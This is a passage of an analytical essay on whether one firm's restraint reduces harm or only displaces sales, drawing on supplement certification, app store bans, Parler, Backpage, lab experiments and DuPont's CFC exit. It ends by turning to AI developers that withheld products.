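The record for ephedra looks better. Some shops dropped this herbal stimulant before the FDA banned it in 2004, and its main active chemical, ephedrine, turned up in only two of the 317 weight-loss products, one in 2010 and one in 2012. Manufacturers may have switched to other stimulants. In a small sample of sports supplements, *Presence and Quantity of Botanical Ingredients With Purported Performance-Enhancing Properties* (2023) found that 12% contained ingredients that the FDA prohibits. One of those ingredients was a stimulant that no country has ever approved as a drug.

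The share of all supplements that contain hidden drugs is uncertain. *Dietary Supplements as Source of Unintentional Doping*, a review of 50 studies, reports undeclared substances in 875 of 3,132 products, or 28%, but researchers often test the types of product they already suspect.

These studies show that banned ingredients stayed on sale somewhere. They don't record which shops had refused the products or where those shops' customers went, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of customers switched to another seller. That share is probably higher for a diet pill that works than for a gummy without vitamin C. Buyers also can't assume that a familiar shop is safe, because the British consumer group Which? found misleading and unsafe supplements at popular health retailers as well as on online marketplaces.

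### When certification rewards care

Certification could solve Akerlof's problem by showing buyers which sellers are careful. An outside body tests a product and lets its maker print a mark on the bottle. But the mark may only change who gets the bad bottles. Suppose 1,000 people buy one bottle each and 600 of the bottles are genuine, so each buyer has a 60% chance of getting a genuine one. The careful brands then get half of their bottles certified, and the 300 buyers who know about the mark choose those. The other 700 buyers are left with 300 genuine bottles and 400 worthless ones, so their chance falls to 43%. Careless brands still sell 400 bottles. They lose sales only if more buyers start looking for the mark or become suspicious of bottles without one.

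Passing NSF's tests for Amazon doesn't entitle a brand to print NSF's mark, which is only for products that meet NSF's own certification standard. NSF reports a pass or a fail to Amazon and the seller, so a shopper can't tell a brand that has passed from one that Amazon hasn't yet asked to take the test. Amazon's rule can still reduce harm by removing bad products, but it gives a brand little reason to do better than the minimum.

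The tester's independence also matters. Amazon sellers choose and pay a tester from an approved list, which had seven names in January 2026, so a strict laboratory could lose business to a lenient one. Shoppers who can't judge a supplement probably can't judge a laboratory either. AI companies that choose their own outside evaluators raise a similar concern. Amazon can limit the problem among its testers by dropping lenient ones, if it checks their work. NSF audits the products it certifies every year and retests them from time to time, which makes its mark harder to earn with one good batch.

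According to Consumer Reports, the websites of certifiers such as NSF and USP list the products that have passed. A product missing from the list may have failed, or its maker may never have applied, so a careless brand can avoid embarrassment by not applying. NOW does publish failures, but a shopper would have to find them and then decide whether to trust a competitor of the brands that failed.

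CVS avoided much of this difficulty by testing every supplement on its shelves. Its customers don't need to compare marks or read test results, as long as they know that CVS tests and other shops may not. Akerlof mentions chains and brand names as ways to earn the trust of buyers who can't judge quality, because a company that expects repeat business has a reputation to lose. Chain Drug Review reports that CVS has described the consumer response as successful, but a comparison with supplement sales at a chain that doesn't test would be better evidence that the programme was profitable.

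Even a trustworthy mark mostly certifies that the label is accurate. Cohen, who has worked closely with NSF, warns in Consumer Reports that a certified supplement could still cause serious side effects. A shop that replaces a mislabelled stimulant with a correctly labelled one gives its customers better information but may not make them much safer.

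## App stores: firms that control access to customers

A supplement maker that CVS turns away can still sell through thousands of other shops, but a phone app developer has only two major stores to sell through. Outside China, nearly every smartphone runs either Apple's or Google's software, and most people install apps only from the store that comes with the phone. A developer that both companies reject loses access to most phone users at once.

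Customers turned away by Apple's and Google's app stores can still go elsewhere, even though no third store of similar size can take over the business, because the two firms control only one route to the product. A customer may find the same service on a website, or install a similar app that the store still allows. If a store removes a single app, its closest substitutes may appear in the same search results. If the store refuses a whole category, customers have to look outside the store, and some won't bother.

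### Limits on loan apps

Apple and Google both ban typical payday loan apps from their stores. Google doesn't allow apps to offer loans that must be repaid in full within 60 days or, in the United States, loans with an annual rate of 36% or more. It had already set these limits for payday loan ads. Apple's limits are almost the same, according to PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure*.

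Borrowing $300 for two weeks from a payday shop usually costs $45, an annual rate of about 390%. At 36% a year, borrowing $300 for 61 days would cost about $18.

Google introduced its cap for apps around 2019, about three years after the advertising ban, and Apple followed in 2020. PPC Land presents Apple's two limits as new in a revision that *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* (Sifaoui, 2025) dates to November 2025. But AppleMagazine lists both limits in its account of the earlier revision.

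Lenders have some room to avoid the rules. Google's definition of a personal loan excludes credit cards and other revolving credit, according to deBanked's *Google Bans Loan Apps From App Store*, so a lender might offer the same money as a credit line. Google also relies on information from lenders, who must state their highest rate and their shortest and longest repayment periods. This helps Google check for apps that charge more than they advertise (Wccftech's *Google Updates Play Store Policies for Personal Loan Apps*). But a borrower agrees to the actual terms inside the app, where a reviewer may never see them.

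In January 2020 the investment firm Hindenburg Research accused the browser company Opera of exploiting this gap. It said Opera described long repayment periods for its loan apps in Google's store but made borrowers in Kenya, India and Nigeria repay within about 30 days. Hindenburg had bet on a fall in Opera's share price, and Opera disputed the report. India's government told parliament in 2023 that Google had removed more than 2,500 loan apps from its store between April 2021 and July 2022. Google was enforcing some rules by then, but it had also let thousands of unacceptable apps into the store.

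Google's 36% cap doesn't apply in India or Kenya, so borrowers there depend on its other rules, including one that bars loan apps from reading a phone's contacts or photos. Lenders in both countries had used contact lists to shame borrowers by messaging their relatives and employers about the debt. A lender that moves to a website can't easily copy the contact list, so this rule could reduce the harm from each loan even if people borrow as much as before.

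### Apps that make fake nude images

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person, usually a woman who hasn't consented, into a fake nude. Both stores prohibit them. According to 9to5Mac, Google bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even if the developer calls the app a prank.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of an American nonprofit, found 55 "nudify" apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's (Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report*, 2026). Both stores carried 38 of them (Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store*), so there were 64 different apps. The project looked again in April. The table combines the project's counts with January figures from Business Today's *Apple, Google pull nudify apps* (2026) and April figures from Android Authority (2026)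 and IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps found in Google's store | 55 | 20 |
| Apps found in Apple's store | 47 | 18 |
| Combined downloads | 705 million | 483 million |
| Combined revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
| Apps Google then removed | 31 | 7 |
| Apps Apple then removed | 24 to 28 | 15 |

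Apple's January figure is a range because Apple said it removed 28 apps and later restored two after their developers revised them, while the investigators counted 24 removals (Particle's *Apple and Google Begin Removing AI ‘Nudify’ Apps*).

The lower counts in April don't necessarily mean that the stores had improved, because the investigation relied on seven search terms, such as "undress" and "face swap", and could have missed other apps. Downloads are also a poor measure of harm. Some of the apps have other uses, so 705 million downloads could have produced far fewer fake nudes than that, or more if some people made hundreds each.

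The investigations show that a store can actively promote apps that its own written rules ban. In April, Campaign for Accountability reported that the stores' autocomplete suggestions and advertisements sometimes led users to the apps. One app, DreamFace, was rated for ages 13 and over in Google's store and nine and over in Apple's, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026).

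A store that keeps selling an app it prohibits hasn't restricted the supply of that app, much like the banks that seem not to have kept their promises on mountaintop mining. The stores' policies banned fake-nude apps, but people had downloaded them hundreds of millions of times, so the policies were a poor measure of the stores' restraint. Both companies removed many of the apps soon after outsiders pointed them out, so they were able to enforce the rule but hadn't looked hard enough for violations.

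Apple and Google also earned money from the apps, because their stores take up to 30% of what users spend. That would be at most $35 million of the $117 million, a trivial sum for either company, so neglect is a more likely explanation than greed. Reviewing apps is also difficult, because a developer can submit an undressing app as a harmless photo editor. If the app depends on another company's AI model, that company's limits on image generation may block the undressing images even when the store's reviewers miss the app.

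### Where Parler's users went

Parler was a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right, with about 2.3 million daily users. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google and Apple removed Parler from their stores. On 11 January, Amazon stopped hosting it, which took the whole service offline until 25 February.

In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied what Parler's users did next. They used data from Nielsen, a market research company that pays people to let it track what they do online. Its panels covered 76,677 Americans on computers and 36,028 on phones. The researchers compared panellists who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with panellists who had spent that long on other fringe sites, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram,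 but not on Parler. Matching the two groups on personal characteristics and earlier activity left 344 Parler users and 652 others.

They then measured how each group's chance of visiting a site on a given day changed after the shutdown. The figures below are the change among Parler users minus the change in the comparison group, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | On computers | On phones |
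|---|---|---|
| Visits to Parler | −7.4 (−10.4 to −4.4) | −17.6 (−21.7 to −13.5) |
| Visits to other fringe sites | +10.9 (5.8 to 15.9) | +15.9 (10.2 to 21.7) |

The researchers found no significant change across all fringe sites combined, including Parler. By this measure, other sites replaced roughly everything Parler's users had lost.

The comparison could underestimate the shift to Gab and Rumble. If the newcomers made those sites livelier, existing users may also have visited more often, and the researchers would have subtracted that increase from the effect. They also counted daily visits, which are a poor measure of how long people stayed or what they read.

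Amazon's decision affected users more than the stores' removals did. When a store removes an app, people who already have it can usually keep using it, and others can open the website. Parler's users lost the app and the website together and still moved elsewhere within weeks. Removal from the stores alone would probably not have reduced their activity on fringe sites more than losing both did.

Whether the move increased harm depends on how people behaved on the new sites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier studies in which removing users or communities reduced harmful activity overall but made those who stayed active more harmful. But *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (2023) found that heavier use of Gettr, another network popular with the far right, wasn't associated with a substantial rise in abuse. Users with accounts on both Gettr and Twitter were more abusive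 on Twitter, where they could argue with political opponents. The study measured only abusive language, though, not other harms such as planning a riot.

### From Craigslist to Backpage

The American classified ads site Craigslist opened an "erotic services" section in 2002, and people used it mostly to advertise prostitution. In 2009, after heavy criticism, Craigslist replaced it with an adult section in which employees reviewed the ads. It closed that section too in 2010, under pressure from state attorneys general. At the time, American law shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted, so Craigslist could probably have kept the section open.

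Some of the advertisements moved to Craigslist's own personals pages. Others went to Backpage, a rival classified site that *Negotiated Safety?* (Tjaden and Makin, 2024) describes as Craigslist's successor. By 2015 Backpage dominated the market, with revenue of about $135 million a year.

Backpage seems to have been a worse host. A Senate investigation concluded in 2017 that the site had knowingly helped sex traffickers, including those who sold children. About three-quarters of the reports of suspected child sex trafficking that a national hotline received from the public concerned advertisements on Backpage. The site's size explains part of that share, but critics of unilateral restraint have good reason to cite this case, because a site that had started to review its advertisements gave up the business and a less scrupulous one took it over.

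The effects of the next closure were measured much better. In March 2018 Congress passed a law that made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. Craigslist removed its personals section two days later, and in April the Department of Justice seized Backpage. Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, compared 153 cities by how many sex advertisements per resident they had on the two sites before the closures. If advertisers moved to other sites, those sites should have grown most in the cities that had relied most on Craigslist and Backpage.

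By the seventh month, each advertisement lost from the two sites had led to 0.73 more on other sites. The average over the whole period after the shutdown was only 0.41, so displacement was still rising when the data ended. More than three-quarters of the increase went to sites based outside the United States, where American law couldn't easily reach them. Customers moved too. Zeng and colleagues report in a 2021 draft that traffic to the ten biggest sites recovered to about half its earlier level within a month and 64% within six months.

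These figures may somewhat overstate displacement, since an advertiser who used to post once on Backpage might post the same advertisement on three smaller sites. They may also be somewhat too low, since some advertisers probably moved to sites that the researchers didn't track. The 2018 closures differ from restraint by one firm because a new law and a police seizure removed the two largest sites together. If Backpage had stayed open, Craigslist's advertisers would have found it even easier to move elsewhere.

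### The dispute about violence

Many sex workers opposed these closures because they used the sites to check clients before meeting them. *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2024) supports their argument. Craigslist opened its erotic section in different cities at different times, so the economists could compare cities that had it with cities that didn't yet. They estimate that the section cut the number of women murdered by 12% to 18% and reported rapes by 7% to 9%. They suggest that sex workers moved indoors, screened clients better and found safer ones.

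Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat (2019), in *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?*, criticised earlier drafts of this study. They argued that it didn't account for other reasons why fewer women were being murdered, and that its data covered all women, so it couldn't show that sex workers were safer. They also objected to using murder to measure safety in general, and to applying results from 2002–2009 to a very different internet. They noted that the estimated reduction in murders had shrunk from 17.4% in one draft to 10% in the next. They complained that no journal had reviewed the work. A journal has since done so, but their objection that the data didn't single out sex workers still matters.

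The estimated effect also looks too large for the number of women involved. The economists' 2017 draft, *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women*, cites estimates of 23 full-time female prostitutes per 100,000 people, and of 204 murders at work a year per 100,000 such women. These imply about one murder a year for every two million people. In the cities that Zeng and colleagues studied, the yearly figure for all murders of women was about 70 per two million people. The figures come from different years, and many women sell sex part-time, but a safer sex trade could cut all murders of women by 12% only if full-time prostitutes were a small fraction of those at risk.

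Tjaden and Makin studied 120 urban areas from 2004 to 2018 and found that murders of women were also lower where people showed more interest in Backpage. This is only an association, and something else that changed in the same places could explain it.

All these findings concern what happened while the sites were in use. Zeng and colleagues studied the 2018 closures and found no significant change in murders of women, reported rapes, trafficking cases or prostitution arrests. They estimated that murders fell by 1.6%, but their standard error implies a range from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 20%, so they could have missed a rise as large as sex workers feared. Their estimate for rape is more precise, ranging from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 8%. The study also can't show what would have happened if the online market had really closed, because most of the advertisements soon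 reappeared elsewhere.

### Other app stores in the European Union

Until recently, if Apple refused an iPhone app, its developer could offer it only on the web. The European Union's Digital Markets Act changed this in March 2024 by requiring Apple to let iPhone users there install apps from other stores. One of the first, AltStore PAL, opened the following month.

In February 2025 AltStore PAL began offering Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography. Apple doesn't allow pornography in its own store. It checks apps from other stores for malware and fraud, but it can't apply its content rules to them. Apple said it was deeply concerned about the risk to children, and objected when AltStore described the app as approved by Apple.

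Hot Tub probably made little difference, since anyone with an iPhone could already watch pornography in a web browser. But other apps that Apple refuses because of their content can reach users the same way. Apple's refusal still has some effect, because users have to find and install the other store first.

ACT (2022), a trade association that receives funding from Apple, had warned of this during a debate over a similar American bill. It argued that letting people install apps from outside the App Store would interfere with enforcing almost all of Apple's guidelines. Hot Tub is evidence for that warning about content, although Apple kept its security checks.

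### Censorship and self-interest

Critics object that two companies shouldn't decide what most people can install. Parler was a lawful service, and neither voters nor a court had any say in its removal. According to TechRound, Apple's guidelines let it reject any app that it thinks crosses a line, and they describe that line with a judge's remark, "know it when I see it". Developers can't easily comply with that standard in advance, whereas a 36% interest cap is clear.

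The stores can also use their rules to protect their own business. Apple's revision capping loan rates also covered services that stream video games. AppleMagazine reports that these services had to submit each game for separate review and let customers pay through Apple, which takes a commission. Apple could defend separate review as a safety measure, but it also burdened companies that compete with its store.

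Apple replies that it reviews every app to keep users safe. In the guidelines that ACT reproduces, it tells developers who dislike its rules that "there is always the open Internet." That is a fair answer where a website works nearly as well as an app, but refusing the app then prevents little harm. The stores can reduce harm most where the web is a poor substitute, which is also where a wrongly rejected developer has the strongest complaint. Barring loan apps from reading contact lists is easy to defend, because the rule is clear and prevents a specific abuse. Removing Parler is harder to defend as a way of reducing harm, because its users quickly found other fringe sites.

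## Whether other firms and lawmakers follow

About a year after Google imposed a 36% cap on loan apps, Apple adopted nearly the same cap, so lenders that Google turned away could no longer switch to the other big store. A firm that copies a rival's restriction stops making the sales its rival gave up. A law has the same effect on firms that would never have copied the restriction voluntarily. If one firm's restraint leads other firms to copy it or lawmakers to require it, it can reduce harm by much more than the firm's market share suggests.

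### When following gets cheaper

Suppose 100 customers would leave a shop in protest at a new age limit, and each of four rival shops is the second choice of 25 of them. If no rival has the limit, the shop loses all 100. If two rivals already have it, the shop may lose only about 50, because the other 50 would face the same limit at their second choice.

A withdrawal is also more effective when other firms follow, because the remaining sellers then replace a smaller fraction of the lost sales.

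However, staying in the market can become more profitable as others leave. Suppose five chains each have 100 customers who buy cigarettes, and 80 of each chain's customers would switch to the remaining sellers if their chain stopped. Once three chains have stopped, the other two have 220 customers each, so the fourth to stop would give up more than twice as much business as the first. We should therefore expect firms to be more willing to copy an age limit, which loses them few sales, than to stop selling a profitable product.

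*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022) considers firms that stay in the market and compete on how careful they are. In one example, two firms charge a fixed price and customers prefer the less careful one. Two doctors who could write false sick notes would fit this example. Suppose they share 100 patients and earn $10 from each, and every patient prefers a doctor who writes notes freely. If both are strict, each treats 50 patients and earns $500. If one turns lax, that doctor gains the other 50 patients and another $500, but all 100 patients get false notes. The extra $500 is $5 per patient, so doctors who would give up at least that much per patient to prevent the false notes will stay strict.

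But if the other doctor is already lax, becoming strict costs $500 and prevents nothing, because every patient goes to the lax one. The same two doctors could therefore end up both strict or both lax, and neither could move the pair from lax to strict alone. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor, could make them both strict, and afterwards neither would want to go back.

### People who doubt that their choice matters

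Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people behave worse in markets, and whether they do so because someone else would do the same anyway. *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) announced the best-known of these experiments, by Armin Falk and Nora Szech. Some participants chose alone between receiving €10 and saving a mouse, and 45.9% chose the money. Others traded, either in pairs or in a market of nine sellers and seven buyers. In the pairs, the mouse died if the seller and buyer agreed on how to split €20. About 72% of sellers in the pairs and 75.9% in the larger market were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less.

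This supports the claim that markets weaken moral restraint, but it is weaker evidence that sellers give in because someone else would sell anyway. In the two-person market, a seller who refused saved the mouse because nobody else could sell it, yet most of the increase had already appeared there. Bargaining may have drawn attention to the price, or sellers may have felt that the buyer shared the blame. The market participants also traded repeatedly, while the others chose only once. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue that the results support the opposite conclusion.

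In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested replacement more directly. They again offered people €10 to let a mouse die, with 124 people choosing alone and 128 in groups of eight. In a group, each person who chose the money received €10, but if even one person did, all eight mice died. Nobody knew what the others had chosen. The mice were healthy surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, though participants learned this only afterwards.

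In a second experiment, people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. A group's €120 donation went ahead only if all eight members gave up their €10. In one version, the eight members chose in turn, knowing what earlier members had done.

| Experiment | Chose the money | Groups that saved the mice or donated |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, alone | 46.0% | – |
| Mice, groups choosing together | 58.6% | 0 of 16 |
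| Charity, alone | 39.7% | – |
| Charity, groups choosing together | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |
| The same groups, second round | 70.8% | 0 of 15 |
| Charity, groups choosing in turn | 72.1% | 2 of 30 |
| The same groups, second round | 86.3% | 2 of 30 |

People who thought they were unlikely to be decisive were much more likely to take the money. In the charity groups that chose together, members had on average thought there was a real chance that all seven others would hold back, but given how people actually chose, the chance was about 0.2%. After seeing the first result, more of them took the money, while people who chose alone hardly changed when they repeated the choice. In the mouse experiment, about 18% of those who were certain that they couldn't make a difference still refused the €10.

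The groups that chose in turn come closest to the situation of a firm that hopes to set an example. In these groups, 32% took the money when no earlier member had, and 95% took it once somebody had. Seventeen of the 30 people who went first held back, but only two of their groups (12%) went on to donate. On average, people going first had put the chance that everyone else would hold back at 31%. In the second round, most of them took the money.

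Falk and colleagues chose a harsh rule, under which one person could undo everyone else's restraint. The rule fits an AI catastrophe that any one firm could cause better than it fits cigarettes, because a chain that stops selling cigarettes can reduce smoking a little even if no rival follows. People in both experiments also had no way to talk, make promises or punish each other, which firms and governments can do.

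A third experiment gives more reason for optimism. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a market in which firms could make a cheap product that cost a bystander money, or a more expensive one that reduced the harm. In Switzerland, many firms and consumers kept choosing the less harmful product, and it sold at a higher price. This generally held even when sellers faced more competition or consumers had less information. Outside the market, participants in China showed as much concern for others as the Swiss did, but the harmful product was more common in their market. In both countries, consumers showed less concern than people who made a similar choice alone. A careful firm may therefore keep some of its customers, though how many depends on what people in that market are used to.

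### When competition leaves care unchanged

Dewatripont and Tirole show that competition may have no effect on how careful firms are if, unlike the doctors in the earlier example, they can change their prices. Suppose an extra safety check costs a firm $1 per customer, and customers dislike it enough to want $2 off the price. The firm can add the check, cut its price by $2 and keep all its customers, at a total cost of $3 per customer. If its owner values the harm prevented at $4 per customer, the check is worth adding whether the firm has two rivals or twenty.

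In general, a firm chooses the level of care, a, at which:

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

W′(a) is the social benefit per customer of slightly more care, and α is the weight the owner gives to that benefit compared with profit. On the right, c′(a) is the extra cost of production, and φ′(a) is the price cut that keeps customers from leaving, which is negative if they like the extra care. The equation does not depend on how many rivals there are or how easily customers switch, because two effects of competition cancel out exactly. Stronger competition makes it easier to lose customers, but it also lowers prices, so each lost customer costs the firm less profit.

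The result depends on three main assumptions: that owners care about harm in proportion to the number of sales, that prices can move freely, and that the cost of care rises in proportion to output. The third matters least. Prices often can't move freely, because a regulator may fix them or the careful firm may already be charging barely enough to cover its costs. When prices are fixed, more competition pushes firms toward whichever version customers prefer, careful or careless.

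If competition is intense and firms can't charge less than their costs, all of them end up about as careful as the profit-making firm whose owner cares least. Dewatripont and Tirole call this a race to the ethical bottom, although pressure from customers, workers and investors still limits how low it goes. In their model, one profit-making firm that enters a highly competitive market of non-profits brings all of them down to its level. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) disputes the more hopeful half of the theory, arguing that markets pass on people's moral values imperfectly and that competition drives out the most ethical suppliers.

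The theory is also about how careful a firm is with the products it sells. It applies to CVS testing its vitamins, but not to CVS giving up cigarettes, because a firm can't win back customers by lowering the price of a product it no longer sells.

### Why a firm that holds back may want a law

A firm that has stopped selling a product gains from a law that makes its rivals stop too, so it may support one without having become any more public-spirited. Its rivals lose an advantage over it, and its own restraint prevents more harm because fewer sellers are left to replace its sales.

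A San Francisco court case shows how strong this interest can be, even in a firm that didn't want to hold back. The city's 2008 ban on selling tobacco in pharmacies exempted grocery stores and big-box retailers with pharmacies inside them. Walgreens, which would have preferred no ban at all, sued over the unequal treatment and won in the California Court of Appeal. The city responded in 2010 by extending the ban to every store with a pharmacy, according to ANR Foundation's *Tobacco Free Pharmacies*. The supermarket chain Safeway then sued and lost.

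### Voluntary action that replaces a law

Restraint can also make a law less likely, and firms may hold back for that reason. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares lobbying by consumers to a new competitor entering a market. Consumers have to spend time and money to organise, so firms can discourage them from lobbying by giving them part of what they want in advance.

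Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth $100 million to consumers, and campaigning for it would cost them $30 million. They would campaign and end up $70 million better off. But if the firms first make voluntary cuts worth $75 million to consumers, the law would add only $25 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The firms avoid the stricter law, and consumers are $5 million better off than if they had campaigned and won. So preventing a law isn't necessarily bad for the public, if the firms keep their promises after the threat has passed.

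Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut toxic emissions more where conservation group membership had risen, which they treat as a sign that regulation was more likely. This suggests that firms respond to the threat of a law, but it doesn't show that their cuts prevented one. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later theoretical paper, concludes that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

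Whether voluntary action weakens support for a law seems to depend on how many firms take part. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental measures by companies. Modest measures reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined. In a summary for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) describes simulations based on these experiments. The pro-regulation side won 68% of the time when companies did nothing, 16% when all of them made small changes, and 4% when all of them made large ones. Large changes by only half of the industry made little difference.

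Even when a whole industry acts together, the effect on support for regulation may be small. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. Reading about Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle deposit laws. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulating insecticides by about three points out of 100. People who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose a law, and this belief was associated with more support. They were also more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier test of a whole industry acting, they found no effect in the full sample, and a fall in support of less than two points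 among people who had understood the material.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, also found that corporate action can raise support for legislation. These experiments suggest that a single firm's restraint is unlikely to turn the public against a law or create much demand for one. But they measure opinions just after people read about a company, and a law also depends on lobbying, court cases and timing. To assess those factors, we have to look at what happened after firms held back.

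### Pharmacies after CVS

No other national drugstore chain followed CVS in giving up tobacco. Walgreens and Rite Aid raised their minimum age for buying it to 21, but only in 2019, five years after CVS stopped selling it. Earlier that year, the FDA had named Walgreens as the worst offender for selling tobacco to minors, according to ANR Foundation, an anti-smoking group. Many states had already raised the age to 21, and Congress did so nationally that December. The two chains were probably responding to regulators and preparing for a law, and CVS probably had at most a minor influence.

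Local bans on tobacco sales in pharmacies began long before CVS stopped selling tobacco. Boston followed San Francisco in December 2008 with a ban covering about 75 pharmacies. CVS and Walgreens both said they would comply, and a CVS spokesperson said the company was already working out how to remove tobacco from its stores, according to Drug Topics. If the spokesperson meant all CVS stores and not just those in Boston, the company was considering the decision more than five years before announcing it.

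By May 2012, 32 Massachusetts cities and towns, with 30% of the state's population, had similar bans on tobacco sales in pharmacies, according to TobaccoFreeRx. Counter Tobacco's *Tobacco Free Pharmacies* counts more than 170 by July 2018, when Massachusetts passed the first statewide ban. Cities and towns therefore added about nine bans a year up to 2012 and at least 22 a year afterwards.

The faster pace fits the idea that CVS made bans easier to pass. But the second period starts more than two years before CVS stopped selling tobacco, and local laws often spread faster once similar laws in neighbouring towns have survived in court. A count for each year from 2012 to 2018 would help separate these explanations.

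The laws may also have influenced CVS. Each town's ban on tobacco in pharmacies reduced the sales CVS would lose by ending tobacco sales everywhere, and kept rival pharmacies there from taking those sales. CVS also published a study of tobacco purchases in San Francisco and Boston after their bans, according to the website Cigarettes and Pharmacies Don't Mix. The same health campaign most likely produced both the early bans and CVS's decision, and CVS may then have helped bring about later bans.

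### Age limits after Dick's

Other retailers soon copied Dick's. Walmart raised its minimum age for guns and ammunition to 21 on the same day, 28 February 2018. Kroger, which sold guns at its Fred Meyer stores, and the outdoor retailer L.L.Bean did the same within about two days. The change mattered for rifles and shotguns, since federal law already stopped licensed dealers from selling handguns to anyone under 21.

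We would expect this pattern when a restriction loses few sales and invites protest. Customers who were angry with Dick's couldn't switch to Walmart to avoid the policy. But Walmart can hardly have designed a national policy in a few hours, so it was probably considering one already. Walmart said in its announcement that recent events had led it to review its policy. Dick's may have affected the timing and made the smaller retailers feel safer, but the Parkland shooting was the main cause of all the retailers' restrictions.

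State laws changed quickly too. On 9 March, nine days after Dick's announced its limit, Florida's governor, Rick Scott, signed a law that raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21. He had proposed the higher age on 23 February, five days before the announcement. Vermont raised its age in April, after police there had arrested a teenager over a planned school shooting. The retailers can't be credited with either law, although their example may have made it a little easier to vote for one. Congress left the federal age for rifles at 18, despite lobbying by Dick's.

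### Ephedra before the federal ban

The supplement chain GNC stopped selling ephedra in mid-2003, and the convenience store chain 7-Eleven also dropped it before the federal ban. The FDA announced the ban that December, and it took effect in April 2004. Judged by these dates alone, the regulator followed the retailers.

The FDA proposed limits on ephedra in 1997, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball player with the Baltimore Orioles, died of heatstroke after taking a supplement containing ephedra. Later that month, the government published a review of the evidence on ephedra's safety and proposed a warning label. Illinois banned ephedra in May. By then, a shop that kept selling it risked lawsuits from customers' families and could expect to lose those sales soon anyway.

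GNC therefore stopped selling ephedra mostly in response to the same deaths that led to the ban, and partly because it expected the ban. Its decision may still have helped, because the FDA no longer faced opposition from a large retailer with ephedra sales to protect. But the FDA had to show that ephedra posed an unreasonable risk, and a retailer's decision to stop selling it was not evidence of that.

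### DuPont and the ozone layer

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the international treaty that ended chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. It required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988 the American chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, announced that it would stop making CFCs. This withdrawal was much larger than CVS's, but it came after the treaty that people sometimes credit it for.

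DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. It worked on substitutes in the late 1970s, then cut back that research around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. The substitutes cost more, so few customers would have bought them while any manufacturer could still sell CFCs. In 1986, after scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, DuPont came out in favour of international limits. It clearly wanted a rule that would bind its rivals too, so that its substitutes would sell.

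Even after the treaty, DuPont at first refused to keep its 1975 promise. When three senators asked it to, its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March 1988 that the science didn't justify such drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced its withdrawal nine days later.

The new evidence explains the timing of DuPont's decision, and the treaty explains why DuPont could afford it. Half of the CFC market was going to disappear anyway, and the treaty's limits meant that rivals couldn't simply expand to serve DuPont's customers. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. DuPont's decision may have contributed, because it is hard to argue that a product is indispensable when its largest manufacturer has promised to stop making it. But the governments had read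 the same report on the ozone layer as DuPont, so they might have agreed to this without its example.

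## AI products that some developers withheld and others sold

When DuPont gave up CFCs, a treaty stopped its rivals from expanding. AI developers that withheld products had no such protection. A company can't serve anyone until it has trained a model, but after that it can serve another million users by renting more computers. Displacement is therefore likely to stay at zero until a rival's version appears and then jump close to 1, so a developer that holds back mostly gains time.

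Withholding a product can keep total harm lower for years, even if a rival then sells a more harmful version. Suppose the withheld product would have done 100 units of harm a month. After five months, a rival replaces 90% of the lost use with a version that is 1.25 times as harmful per use, which does 112.5 units a month. The delay prevented 500 units of harm, and the extra 12.5 units a month would take 40 months to cancel that out. This calculation leaves out any good the product would have done in the meantime.

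### Facial recognition for police

Within four days in June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies stopped offering facial recognition to American police. CNN (2020) reported that IBM said it was leaving the market, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until there was a national law.

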